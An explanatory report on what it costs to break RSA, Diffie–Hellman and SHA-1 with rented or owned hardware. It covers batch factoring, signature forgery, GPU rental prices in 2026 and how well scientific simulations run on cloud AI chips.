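The best-known example concerns Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which two computers use to agree on a secret over a public line. Both use the same public prime p and public number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other does the same with its own secret b, and each can then calculate the shared key. An eavesdropper has to work backwards from the remainder to a, a problem called the discrete logarithm. A version of the number field sieve solves it. The two steps that need the most computation, sieving and linear algebra, depend only on p, and the step that depends on a particular exchange is short.

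Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that one large precomputation can expose many connections, because millions of servers use the same few primes. After a week of precomputation for one 512-bit prime, they could find the secret behind an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that precomputation for a 1,024-bit prime would take about 45 million core-years, and thought that a state could afford it with special hardware. Breaking the most common 1,024-bit prime would have let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18% of the million most popular secure websites. Breaking a second prime would have exposed traffic to 66% of the virtual private networks they surveyed and 26% of the servers that use SSH, a protocol for remote login. With so many connections exposed, the cost per target would be very small even if the total were hundreds of millions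 of dollars.

The cost estimate is out of date. In 2019, Boudot and colleagues solved a 240-digit discrete logarithm with only about three times as much computing as factoring RSA-240 took. At that ratio, a discrete logarithm modulo a 1,024-bit prime would take a few million core-years. Giving every server its own prime would remove most of the attacker's saving, but perhaps not all of it. *Discrete Logarithm Factory* (2023) describes ways to share part of the sieve's work between different number systems, including some of 1,024 bits.

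An attacker can share part of the sieving across RSA keys, even though every key has its own N. In the toy example of the previous section, writing 3,233 in base 14 gave the polynomials x³ + 2x² + 6x + 13 and x − 14. Writing 3,127 in base 14 gives x³ + x² + 13x + 5 and the same x − 14. An attacker can therefore list all the pairs (a, b) for which a − 14b splits into small primes once, then test that list against the other polynomial for each number. The pair (−1, 1) works for both numbers. It gives −15 for a − 14b, and the other polynomial gives 8 for 3,233 and −8 for 3,127.

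In theory, attacking many keys together saves a lot of computation. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, measured computation as chip area multiplied by running time, so that memory counts too. By that measure, they reduced the constant in the exponent from 1.976 for a single key to 1.704 per key in a large batch. At 1,024 bits, ignoring the o(1) terms, which can be large at this size, this means batches of about six million keys, each requiring nearly 5,000 times less area-time than a key attacked alone. Savings in practice have been smaller. Kleinjung, Bos and Lenstra (2014), in *Mersenne Factorization Factory*, shared one side of the sieving among seventeen numbers of the special form 2ⁿ − 1 and expected to save a little over half the work.

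In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a better method, found by its AI agents, for breaking keys in bulk. It makes each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to break than earlier bulk methods do, according to the Dutch report WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026). The shared preparation costs about as much as breaking one key, according to Antipov. Even if each additional key were only 30 times cheaper than a key attacked alone, an attacker would pay about $28 million to prepare and then a little under $1 million per key. A hundred keys would cost about $120 million, or $1.2 million each, instead of the $2.8 billion needed to attack them separately. Nobody has yet implemented the method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

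### Forging signatures without factoring the key

Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria used a 2007 method to carry out the 1,380 core-year forgery attack on 1,024-bit RSA announced in September 2026.

The method relies on the fact that multiplying plain RSA signatures produces new valid ones. The signature on a number m is a number that, when raised to a public power and divided by N, leaves the remainder m. Multiplying the signature on 2 by the signature on 3 therefore gives a valid signature on 6. An attacker who collects enough signatures on suitable numbers can build new ones by multiplication and division. The hard part is finding a combination that produces the message the attacker wants, and the attack uses techniques from the number field sieve to find one.

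The team needed 2³² signatures, about 4.3 billion, from a device holding the key. Preparation took about 1,200 core-years and can be reused for any later forgery with the same key. The forgery itself took about 180 core-years. At 5 cents per core-hour, the whole attack cost about $600,000, and each further forgery would cost about $79,000. By the estimate above, factoring the key would have taken at least 360 times as much computation.

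Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, puts the attack "within state-actor reach". Many organisations smaller than a state could afford the computing, but the signatures are harder to get. A device that signs 1,000 numbers a second would need 50 days to answer all the requests, and it would have to sign whatever numbers the attacker chose. Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, stresses that the attack works only on signatures without padding, the fixed data that most systems add to a message before signing it. The attack would be most useful to someone with temporary access to a signing device, because the attacker can make the requests before deciding what to forge and can still produce signatures after the access ends.

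Two months later, DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers including Thomé, repeated the attack on the same key. They used 391 core-years instead of 1,380, which lowers the cost to about $170,000. The calculation took 3.2 days instead of five months, on up to 300,000 cores and 16 GPUs. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed the errors without manual debugging. Antipov attributes the saving mainly to better code and organisation, with the mathematics unchanged. The team used a software simulation of the signing device and a test problem known in advance, so the experiment measured the cost of the computation but not the difficulty of collecting four billion signatures from a real device.

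The team also found that padding, which Schneier regarded as protection, doesn't always make the attack harder. A 1,024-bit key signs blocks of 128 bytes, and one common padding format adds no difficulty if the attacker controls at least 65 of those bytes. The attack is much harder if the attacker controls only a 32-byte hash, a short fingerprint of the message. DeepMind has a new method for this case too, which it estimates is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but the team hasn't run it on keys of realistic size. This kind of attack doesn't apply when the device calculates the hash itself.

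TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the September attack also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. These keys remain far too expensive to attack, and Kovacs reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more are still secure after DeepMind's work.

The forgery also offers a rare comparison of theory with practice. For the 2007 method, the constant in the exponent is between about 1.53 and 1.58, depending on the variant, against 1.923 for factoring. Taken literally, the formula implies that a forgery is at least 45,000 times cheaper than factoring at 1,024 bits. In the September experiment, it was 360 to 725 times cheaper. The formula is much more reliable for comparing two key lengths under one method than for comparing two methods, and the theoretical savings from bulk factoring deserve the same caution.

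Even with that discount, better methods have lowered costs faster than better chips could have. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, cheaper chips take about three and a half years to produce a 3.5-fold saving. DeepMind's version of the forgery achieved that saving less than two months after the original. At that rate, cheaper chips would need ten years to bring the cost of factoring a 1,024-bit key down to the present cost of factoring RSA-896, and about 70 years to do the same for a 2,048-bit key, though a new method could make either reduction in a day.

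Prices based on published methods are only upper limits. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to urge a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. He doesn't think that anyone has broken today's encryption. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the findings make RSA keys cheaper to break.

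## How does renting by the hour change who can take part?

A cloud provider charges about the same for a thousand GPUs for one hour as for one GPU for a thousand hours. In October 2026, either option would have cost $3,530 at the median advertised rate for an H100, based on EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The thousand GPUs finish about six weeks sooner if the work divides perfectly among them.

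A buyer doesn't have this choice, because finishing sooner means buying more chips:

*up-front cost of buying = (GPU-hours ÷ hours until the deadline) × price per GPU*

Renting GPUs by the hour costs the same whatever the deadline. Factoring RSA-260 in two weeks took about 350 GPUs. Buying them at $40,000 each would cost $14 million, while the market cost of the computation was $414,000. Renting avoids the purchase and shortens the wait, but someone still has to pay for the same number of GPU-hours.

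### A machine for one cipher, and 19 servers for two days

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted to show that the US government's standard cipher, DES, was too weak. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The group spent just under $250,000 on a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips that tried about 90 billion keys per second in total. The machine could try every key in nine days, and it found the key for that year's public challenge in 56 hours. The chips could only search for DES keys, and the group had to pay for nearly all of them before it could try the first key.

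Eleven years later, in *Practical Cryptanalysis of ISO/IEC 9796-2 and EMV Signatures*, Coron, Naccache and colleagues described a forgery they had computed on rented machines for about $800. They used 19 of Amazon's eight-core servers, at 80 cents an hour each, for a little over two days. Including setup and adjustments, the job took about 1,100 server-hours, or about one core-year.

The attack applied to a standard format for RSA signatures. Like the 2026 forgery, it multiplied together signatures on numbers that split into small primes. Each message could be tested for this property independently, so each core could work through its own family of messages. The matrix was small enough for a single PC. The attack forged a signature for a 2,048-bit RSA number that nobody can factor.

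The attack cost only $800 partly because the servers were cheap and partly because the team had a faster method for spotting numbers that split into small primes. This method was about 1,000 times faster than the trial division in the 1999 version of the attack, which would have cost something like $800,000 on the same servers. The team also considered COPACOBANA, a code-breaking machine built from reprogrammable chips, but decided that the rented servers were fast enough.

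The team had to use the servers Amazon offered. Each core had less than a gigabyte of memory, so the team searched with about half the ideal number of primes. One server failed halfway through, and the team lost its intermediate results. Customers also needed Amazon's special approval to run more than 20 servers at once. Twenty were enough for this forgery, but the team estimated that forging a signature in the related format used by payment cards would cost $45,000. At 80 cents an hour, that is about 56,000 server-hours, or nearly four months on 20 servers.

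### A 512-bit key for $75

In 1999 a large academic collaboration took seven months to factor a 512-bit RSA number. By 2012 one person could do it in 72 hours on a single Amazon machine. In *Factoring as a Service* (2015), Valenta, Cohney and colleagues cut the time to under four hours and the cost to $75.

The computation took about 3,170 CPU-hours, including 2,800 for sieving and 250 for the matrix. Amazon charged a guaranteed rate of $1.783 an hour for a machine with 36 virtual cores. It also auctioned unused machines, and bids as low as 35 cents an hour could succeed. If each virtual core counts as one CPU, the job needed about 88 machine-hours, which would cost $157 at the guaranteed rate and $31 at the lowest auction price.

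Valenta and colleagues could not rent as many cheap machines as they wanted. They found that Amazon was running close to capacity, and prices spiked when they launched a cluster of 50. The matrix step caused more trouble. With the first program they tried, adding machines made this step slower because the machines spent so long waiting for one another's data. They switched to another program, used Amazon's faster network, and deliberately sieved for longer than necessary. Extra relations give the filtering step more to choose from, which produces a smaller matrix. This shifted work from the matrix step to sieving, which suits rented machines better because it requires less communication between them.

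Paying for speed also had diminishing returns. If the work divided perfectly, polynomial selection and sieving would take about 76 minutes on 64 machines and 19 minutes on 256. The extra machines would save less than an hour, and the matrix step would be no faster. Large clusters were also more prone to failures.

US export rules of the 1990s had restricted software sold abroad to 512-bit RSA keys, and in March 2015 more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted them. By September the share had fallen to under 8%, but among mail servers that offered encryption it was 31%. An eavesdropper could break the encryption on these servers for $75. That price covers one run of an existing program, not the research that went into writing it, which Amazon sponsored.

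A 512-bit RSA key can now be broken without renting computers. *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days* (2022) describes factoring one on a six-core desktop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Four days on six cores is 576 core-hours.

Using GPUs doesn't automatically make it cheaper to factor a 512-bit RSA number. Heinrichs and Januszewski needed 701 GPU-hours for RSA-155, which would cost between $1,900 and $2,500 at October 2026 prices, at least 25 times what Valenta's team paid eleven years earlier. Their cost is higher because their program uses the quadratic sieve, which is much slower than the number field sieve at this size. Communication between machines wasn't the cause, since they sieved on 64 H100s but used just one for the matrix.

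Scaling down Weis's run for RSA-896 with the standard formula suggests that factoring a 512-bit number with the number field sieve would take about one GPU-hour, or $3 to $4. This is a long extrapolation, and a program tuned for huge numbers may waste much of a GPU on a small one. But the same formula works well for ordinary processors over almost the same range. Scaling down RSA-250 gives 630 core-hours, close to the 576 on the desktop.

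### Nine hundred gaming cards

The next attack cost about a thousand times as much. Signing software usually signs only a file's hash, or fingerprint, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. SHA-1 was the standard hash function for nearly two decades. In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, presented the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint whose opening parts an attacker could choose freely. They used the attack to make two encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in an attacker's. Anyone who vouched for the attacker's key with a SHA-1 signature would unknowingly also vouch for the false key in the victim's name.

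Leurent and Peyrin ran their computation for two months on 900 rented GTX 1060s, a cheap graphics card for gamers. They had estimated 107 GPU-years, which would cost $45,000 at $35 per card per month, but they paid $75,000. Nine hundred cards for two months is 150 GPU-years, 40% more than the estimate, and the price works out at about $42 per card per month, 19% more. They attribute the extra GPU time to tuning the attack during the rental, and note that luck also makes a large difference. The price was higher because people used the same cards to mine cryptocurrency, so rents followed cryptocurrency prices.

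Buying the cards at their launch price of about $250 each would have cost $225,000, not including the computers to house them. Renting cost only about 5 cents per GPU-hour because the provider used gaming and mining cards in ordinary PCs. Both phases of the attack divide easily into independent parts, so the team did not need the large memories and fast links that make data-centre GPUs expensive.

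Gaming cards are still good value for such work. In tests by Heinrichs and Januszewski, an RTX 5070 Ti factored RSA-100 in 85 seconds, and an H100 took 51. The gaming card launched at $749 in 2025. An H100 costs $25,000 to $35,000, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Someone whose loosely coupled job fits in 16 gigabytes of memory can therefore avoid most of the competition with AI companies for chips, if they can afford the electricity and space for many cards.

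### What a GPU costs per hour in late 2026

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) lists on-demand H100 rates from about $2 to $12 an hour. The page belongs to a company that rents out GPUs, but other sources give a similarly wide range. The table applies some of these prices to the earlier hypothetical job of 100,000 GPU-hours.

| Terms for one H100 | Date | Price per hour | Cost of 100,000 GPU-hours |
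|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptible, cheapest listing | June 2026 | $0.95 | $95,000 |
| On-demand, cheapest listing | June 2026 | $1.90 | $190,000 |
| Index of actual transactions | mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $274,000 |
| Median advertised rate | mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $353,000 |
| Amazon, reserved and prepaid | October 2026 | $5.97 | $597,000 |
| On-demand, most expensive large cloud | November 2026 | $12.29 | $1.23 million |

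The two lowest prices come from *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026), an anonymous price tracker, and the Amazon price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). Lu's estimate for RSA-260 implies a rate of $3.50, almost the same as the median advertised rate. Customers who negotiate often pay less than the advertised rate, and at the transaction price his computation would have cost about $324,000.

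Newer chips cost more to rent. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour, its successor the H200 at $4.56 and the still newer B200 at $6.75. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. These are "implied" prices and aren't comparable with Ornn's, so the 41% gap between the two B200 figures doesn't show that rents rose by that much.

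But rents rose over the year. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in the month to 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. The cloud provider Nebius then raised its on-demand rates for four NVIDIA GPUs by between 17% and 21% from 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026).

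The H100 went on sale in 2022, and it is unusual for a chip to become more expensive four years later. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had raised large sums. The same demand pushed up the prices of memory, fibre-optic cables, data-centre space and gas turbines, which makes new capacity more expensive to build. 정 adds that companies unable to get enough of NVIDIA's newest chips turned to the H100.

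A code-breaker or physicist renting an H100 therefore competes with AI companies, much as Leurent and Peyrin competed with cryptocurrency miners. The 22% rise added $59,000 to the cost of a 100,000-GPU-hour job in a month. The price is also too unstable to plan around. In the 30 days before Ornn's September figure, it moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 an hour.

### Paying for certainty

Prices vary partly because the terms differ. An on-demand customer can start at any time and keeps the machine until they choose to stop. With interruptible capacity, often called spot, the provider can take the machine back when someone else will pay more. A reserved customer commits to a fixed period, from days to years, and is guaranteed the machines for that time.

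Spot suits sieving well. If the provider reclaims a machine, the project loses the batch that machine was working on and somebody else's machine can redo it. Interruptions waste part of what the customer pays for:

*cost per useful hour = spot price ÷ (1 − share of hours wasted)*

In the June listings, the spot price is $0.95 and the on-demand price is $1.90, so spot is cheaper as long as interruptions waste less than half of the hours. A project can keep the waste far below half by saving its results every few minutes.

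The matrix step is a poor fit for spot machines, because every machine holds a piece of the calculation and losing one stops them all. They can restart from saved data, but if 50 machines each drop out about once every 100 hours, the group stops about every two hours. A careful renter would use spot machines for the sieve and pay for a reserved cluster with fast links for the matrix. For RSA-260, the matrix step took less than a tenth of the GPU time, so paying twice as much per hour for it would have added about 9% to the total cost.

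### When is owning cheaper?

The comparison depends on how much of the time the machines would be busy. Setting the cost of a year's ownership equal to the cost of renting only the hours used gives the break-even point:

*break-even share of hours = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly staff and building) ÷ [8,760 × (rental price − power per hour)]*

Purchase prices vary almost as much as rents. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts a server with eight H100s at $200,000 to $320,000, or $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* (2026) puts NVIDIA's own eight-GPU system, the DGX H100, at more than $400,000, or more than $50,000 per GPU.

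NVIDIA rates this system at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. If cooling adds 30% to power use and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about 13 cents per GPU-hour. The table also uses the earlier illustrative figures of four years of use and $2,800 a year for staff and building.

| Rental price per hour | $25,000 per GPU | $40,000 per GPU | $50,000 per GPU |
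|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | 40% | 56% | 67% |
| $3.53 (median advertised) | 30% | 43% | 51% |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | 18% | 25% | 30% |

A group that buys GPUs for $40,000 each, when it could rent them for $2.74 an hour, has to keep them busy 56% of the time over four years for buying to cost no more than renting. A team that needs them for a single two-week attack would use them only 1% of that time.

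The result depends on how long the chips remain useful. The investor Michael Burry has argued that big technology companies assume too long a life for their AI chips, which makes their profits look larger. The rising rents for the H100 are evidence against his claim, at least for this chip. If the owner could resell a $40,000 GPU for $10,000 after four years, the break-even point at $2.74 would fall from 56% to 45%. Interest at 8% a year on the average amount still invested would instead raise it from 56% to about 63%.

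GMI Cloud, which sells rentals, recommends that most organisations rent unless they need more than 10,000 GPU-hours a month for several years, or about 14 GPUs running continuously. This rule is based on total hours, but whether owning saves money depends mainly on the share of time the GPUs are busy. A laboratory that keeps eight H100s busy 90% of the time uses only about 5,300 GPU-hours a month, yet it would save money by owning them at any of the prices in the table. Size does matter for staff costs, because a single server needs an administrator almost as much as ten do.

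A long rental contract loses much of the advantage of renting. At the March price of $2.35 an hour, a one-year contract costs about $20,600 per GPU whether or not the customer uses it. Owning a $40,000 GPU and running it constantly costs about $13,900 a year. The customer pays the extra $6,700 to avoid the up-front cost and be free to leave after a year, which is reasonable for a start-up that may close by then.

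### What money by the hour doesn't buy

GPUs listed for rent may not be available. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out in early 2026, and customers were keeping the machines they had despite price increases. Someone who needed 350 GPUs for two weeks could find none to rent because other companies were holding on to GPUs they didn't need at the time, for fear of not getting them back. Buying may not be quick either. GMI Cloud gives a wait of 6 to 12 months for new H100 servers, while Fluence says two to three weeks. Both companies sell rentals, and the wait probably depends on the supplier and the size of the order.

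Large clouds also set a minimum purchase by selling H100s only in groups of eight, bundled with processors, memory and support. A student who wants to test a program on one GPU has to go to a smaller provider or pay for seven more. Customers pay for Amazon's reserved blocks in advance, before they know whether their program works at full scale. A new customer may also need the provider's approval, as with Amazon's limit of 20 servers in 2009.

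Charges for moving data are a minor problem in code-breaking, and they were negligible for the 2009 forgery. Large cloud providers charge customers for each gigabyte they take out, starting at about 8 cents according to Fluence. At that rate, moving the roughly two terabytes of relations for RSA-260 would cost about $160. A project that produces a petabyte of results would face a charge of $80,000, enough to make a customer hesitate to change providers partway through.

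Governments can forbid providers to serve customers in certain countries, and for those customers the hourly price makes no difference.

### Who gained most?

Renting by the hour mainly benefits people who have an occasional job that can easily be split across machines and a budget between a few dozen dollars and about $100,000. University cryptographers are the clearest example. Academic groups carried out the 2009 forgery, the 512-bit factorisation and the SHA-1 attack, none of which justified building a machine. Criminals with a single target also gained, since breaking a 512-bit key for $75 requires no laboratory and leaves them with no suspicious hardware.

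Renting did much less for organisations that compute all year round, which are usually better off owning their hardware. It also changed little for intelligence agencies, which could already afford a $250,000 machine in 1998. Renting helps least with tightly coupled work, which needs many well-connected GPUs in the same building at the same time, and those are the hardest to get in a shortage.

There is less evidence about computations that cost several hundred thousand dollars. Anyone with $414,000 could in principle have rented the GPUs for RSA-260, but the people who set the records of September 2026 had idle GPUs at their employers. Skill may have mattered as much as money, but Cognition's public code now removes much of the need for it. To factor RSA-280, a renter would mainly need about $2.2 million and a provider with several hundred GPUs to spare.

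## Which scientific computations can run on rented AI chips?

Most of the work in factoring suits rented machines well because it consists of independent batches of whole-number arithmetic, but much scientific work is different. Whether a scientific computation runs well on rented AI chips depends on how much its parts must communicate, how much memory they need and how precise the arithmetic must be.

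If a simulation fits in one GPU's memory, a scientist can run thousands of copies with different inputs on machines that never exchange data. A larger simulation has to be split across several GPUs, which then have to communicate constantly. Suppose a fluid simulation divides a box into 1,024 cells along each side and stores 20 eight-byte numbers per cell. It needs 172 gigabytes, slightly more than two H100s hold. Halving the width of the cells takes eight times the memory, or at least 18 H100s, and about 16 times the work, because smaller cells usually also require shorter time steps. Ten times the budget therefore buys only about 1.8 times as much detail in each direction.

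### The IceCube run of 2019

IceCube is a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, with 5,160 light sensors deep in the ice. A neutrino that hits the ice can produce charged particles that give off light. To work out where the neutrino came from, physicists need to know how the ice absorbs and scatters this light, so they simulate the light and compare the results with what the sensors record.

In the simulation, each GPU thread takes one photon and calculates how far it travels before the ice scatters it. If the photon has reached a sensor or the ice has absorbed it, the thread takes another photon. Otherwise, the thread picks a new direction for the photon and repeats the calculation. The photons don't affect each other. The program mostly uses 32-bit numbers, and each job needs less than five gigabytes of GPU memory, according to *The anachronism of whole-GPU accounting* (2022).

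*Running a Pre-Exascale, Geographically Distributed, Multi-Cloud Scientific Simulation* (Sfiligoi, Wuerthwein and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to run this program on every GPU the team could rent. On 16 November 2019 they started machines in 28 regions of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, and at the peak they had about 51,500 GPUs of eight generations working. The run lasted just over three hours and used 97,300 GPU-hours, or about 11 GPU-years. HPCwire reports that on this task the rented pool's peak performance was almost 90% of that of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The organisers expected to do about a month of IceCube's usual simulation work in an hour.

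The team wasn't allowed to publish what it paid. At list prices for interruptible machines, the hours it used across all types of chip would have cost about $38,000. HPCwire reports that the team expected to spend $120,000 to $150,000, from a grant of almost $300,000. Part of the difference may come from full-price machines, which cost about three times as much, and from thousands of machines that the team's automatic procedure failed to shut down.

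The money was available, but the most time-consuming part of the preparation was persuading the three providers to sell so many GPU machines to one customer. Their staff initially said they had no authority to raise the limits that far.

Renting everything at once was also inefficient because it included old chips. A K520 needed 310 minutes for a test job that a V100 finished in 24. The two oldest types of GPU accounted for about a quarter of the hours but less than 8% of the scientific output. In a second experiment, the organisers used only the most cost-effective interruptible machines and kept 15,000 GPUs running, according to insideHPC's *Second GPU Cloudburst Experiment Paves the Way for Large-scale Cloud Computing* (2020). Spreading the work over two weeks was better still. Sfiligoi, Wolter and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding IceCube GPU computing into the Clouds*, report spending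 about $58,000 this way, which bought more than four times as much arithmetic as the three-hour run and roughly doubled the GPU time available to IceCube during those weeks.

Similar work can also run on volunteers' computers. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, sends small jobs to home computers whose owners donate the processor time and electricity. In spring 2020, when many people joined to help study the coronavirus, its organisers estimated the network's speed at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, over twice the peak of the IceCube run.

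Protein simulations are less obviously suited to scattered machines than photon simulations. Each step depends on the one before, so extra computers can't split one long simulation into stretches of time and run them at once. Folding@home, a volunteer project, instead runs many short simulations from different starting shapes and combines the results statistically. But a volunteer project can't choose its chips or count on results by a given date. It also has to check the work strangers send in, and it needs a cause that appeals to the public.

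### Why fluids and particle physics need fast links

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and advances them all in short time steps. What happens in a cell depends on its neighbours in the previous step. Each GPU takes a block of cells, and after every step it sends the values at the edges of its block to the GPUs with the neighbouring blocks. No GPU can finish its next step until its neighbours' values arrive. If the GPU doesn't calculate while it waits, the running time is:

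*time per step = cells per GPU ÷ cells updated per second + edge data ÷ link speed + delay per message*

With eight times as many GPUs, each has an eighth as many cells to update but a quarter as much edge data to send, because a block's surface shrinks more slowly than its volume. The delay per message stays the same. As the number of GPUs grows, each one therefore spends a larger share of its time waiting.

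The big clouds' networks differ enough in speed to affect the bill. In *Evaluating the Cloud for Capability Class Leadership Workloads*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lange, Papatheodore and colleagues (2023) tested servers with eight A100s each. A Microsoft Azure server could exchange 200 gigabytes per second with other servers, compared with 50 for an Amazon server.

Suppose the box with 1,024 cells along each side runs on 512 GPUs. Each GPU updates a billion cells per second and sends 100 bytes for each edge cell. The arithmetic takes 2.1 milliseconds per step. Ignoring message delays, sending the edge data adds 0.4 milliseconds at Azure's speed and 1.6 milliseconds at Amazon's. The same simulation uses almost 50% more GPU-hours on Amazon's network, and the customer pays for the GPUs even while they are idle.

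Lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks and gluons interact, is even more demanding. It uses a four-dimensional grid of points in space and time, so each block has eight faces instead of six. The Oak Ridge team ran a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 × 128 points on up to 512 GPUs. If each GPU takes a block 16 points wide in every direction, it has 65,536 points to update and half that number on its faces, whereas edge cells make up less than 5% of the block in the fluid example. The calculation also produces a long chain of grid states, each computed from the last, so separate machines can't simply take different parts of the chain.

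### Laboratories that tried the cloud

*Evaluating the Suitability of Commercial Clouds for NASA’s High Performance Computing Applications* (Chang, Hood and colleagues, 2018) compared NASA's Pleiades and Electra supercomputers with two commercial clouds, using only CPUs. Every run was faster on NASA's machines than on the closest match at Amazon. Amazon's servers were connected at 10 to 25 gigabits per second, and NASA's at 56 to 100. Full scientific applications cost at least 1.9 times as much on Amazon as at NASA, and a set of standard benchmarks cost 5.8 to 12 times as much. NASA's costs included staff, power and the building, while the cloud costs covered only the computing.

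The test excluded NASA's most heavily used programs because export controls kept them out of the cloud. The team did think that jobs that fit on a single server could move to rented machines, which would shorten the queue for the remaining jobs.

Cloud networks had improved by the 2023 Oak Ridge tests. A materials code called LSMS scaled well to 2,048 GPUs on Azure, and a small weather model ran about as well on 256 Azure servers as on Summit. The main difficulty was getting the machines. Each provider at first offered at most 32 A100 servers, and Google couldn't supply any, so the team used older V100s there. The clouds' networks also didn't scale past about 1,000 servers, while the largest scientific jobs regularly use several thousand.

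In *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (2025), Sochat, Milroy and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory compared three clouds with two clusters at a major computing centre, using 11 scientific test programs and benchmarks. They wanted 256 recent GPUs from each cloud but couldn't get them from any, so they used V100s, which were three generations old.

The results varied by program. A solver for large systems of equations ran faster in the clouds than on the laboratory's GPU cluster, but the laboratory's CPU cluster was faster than the clouds. LAMMPS, which simulates atoms, ran faster at the laboratory on both CPUs and GPUs. Laghos, which simulates compressed gas, ran about ten times as fast at the laboratory as in the clouds, where it slowed down so much beyond 64 servers that the team couldn't finish the runs. It also crashed on the laboratory's cluster at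 larger sizes, so the software may be part of the problem.

Renting also took work that the hourly price doesn't reflect. One Azure server repeatedly started with seven working GPUs instead of eight, and releasing it didn't help because Azure assigned the same server again.

### Why new AI chips can be worse for science

A 64-bit (double-precision) floating-point number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven, and the 8-bit numbers common in AI about one. Small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A program that counts by adding 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number gets stuck at 16,777,216, because the format has too few digits to represent the next whole number.

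AI models tolerate low-precision arithmetic much better than many scientific computations do. Low-precision arithmetic also takes far less silicon, because the size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A company that sells most of its chips to AI developers therefore has good reason to replace 64-bit circuits with 8-bit ones.

The table gives NVIDIA's peak rates in trillions of operations per second. The 64-bit figures come from TechBriefly (2026) and *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026).

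| Chip | Native 64-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit operations per 64-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | about 2,000 | 60 |
| B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 110 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

The H100 does 64-bit arithmetic about twice as fast when it multiplies matrices. The B300 is newer than the B200 and costs more to rent, but it has about a thirtieth of the 64-bit speed. At the implied rental prices of late November 2026, native 64-bit arithmetic cost about 35 times as much on a B300 as on a B200. Rubin restores most of the lost speed, but AMD reduced 64-bit speed from 79 trillion operations per second on its MI355X to 5 trillion on the MI455X.

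Arithmetic on these chips can be slow enough to hold back even programs that do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. Defenders of the designs usually argue that most simulations wait for memory anyway, so a faster arithmetic unit wouldn't help them. Matsuoka gives the counterexample of a grid calculation that performs half an operation for every byte it reads. The B300's memory delivers eight trillion bytes per second, enough for four trillion operations, but the chip can do only 1.3 trillion.

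In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026), Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code on AMD chips of the MI355X generation and found that memory speed limited most of them. They project that the 64-bit units would instead limit about 50 of the pieces on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit parts

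Software can make up for some of the missing circuits by splitting precise numbers into smaller ones. For example, a device that handles only two digits at a time can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It does four small multiplications, then shifts and adds the results to get 7,006,652. The original Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices, but doubling the number of pieces can quadruple the number of multiplications.

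A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders. For example, 17 and 23 can be multiplied using their remainders after division by 7, 8 and 9. These are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing each product by the same divisor leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with these remainders is 391, which is 17 times 23. Each extra divisor adds only one more small multiplication. With 8-bit integers, a matrix product needs 15 or 16 divisors to match double precision.

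Emulation saves time on large matrices because the work of multiplying them grows faster with size than the work of converting them. On a GB300, a system with B300 chips, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied matrices with 32,768 rows and columns 67 times as fast by emulation as with the native 64-bit units. This was also about twice as fast as native arithmetic on a B200. Emulation was slower than the native units for matrices with 384 rows. With 40,960 rows, emulation with 8-bit integers needed up to three times as much memory as native multiplication, and the B200 ran out.

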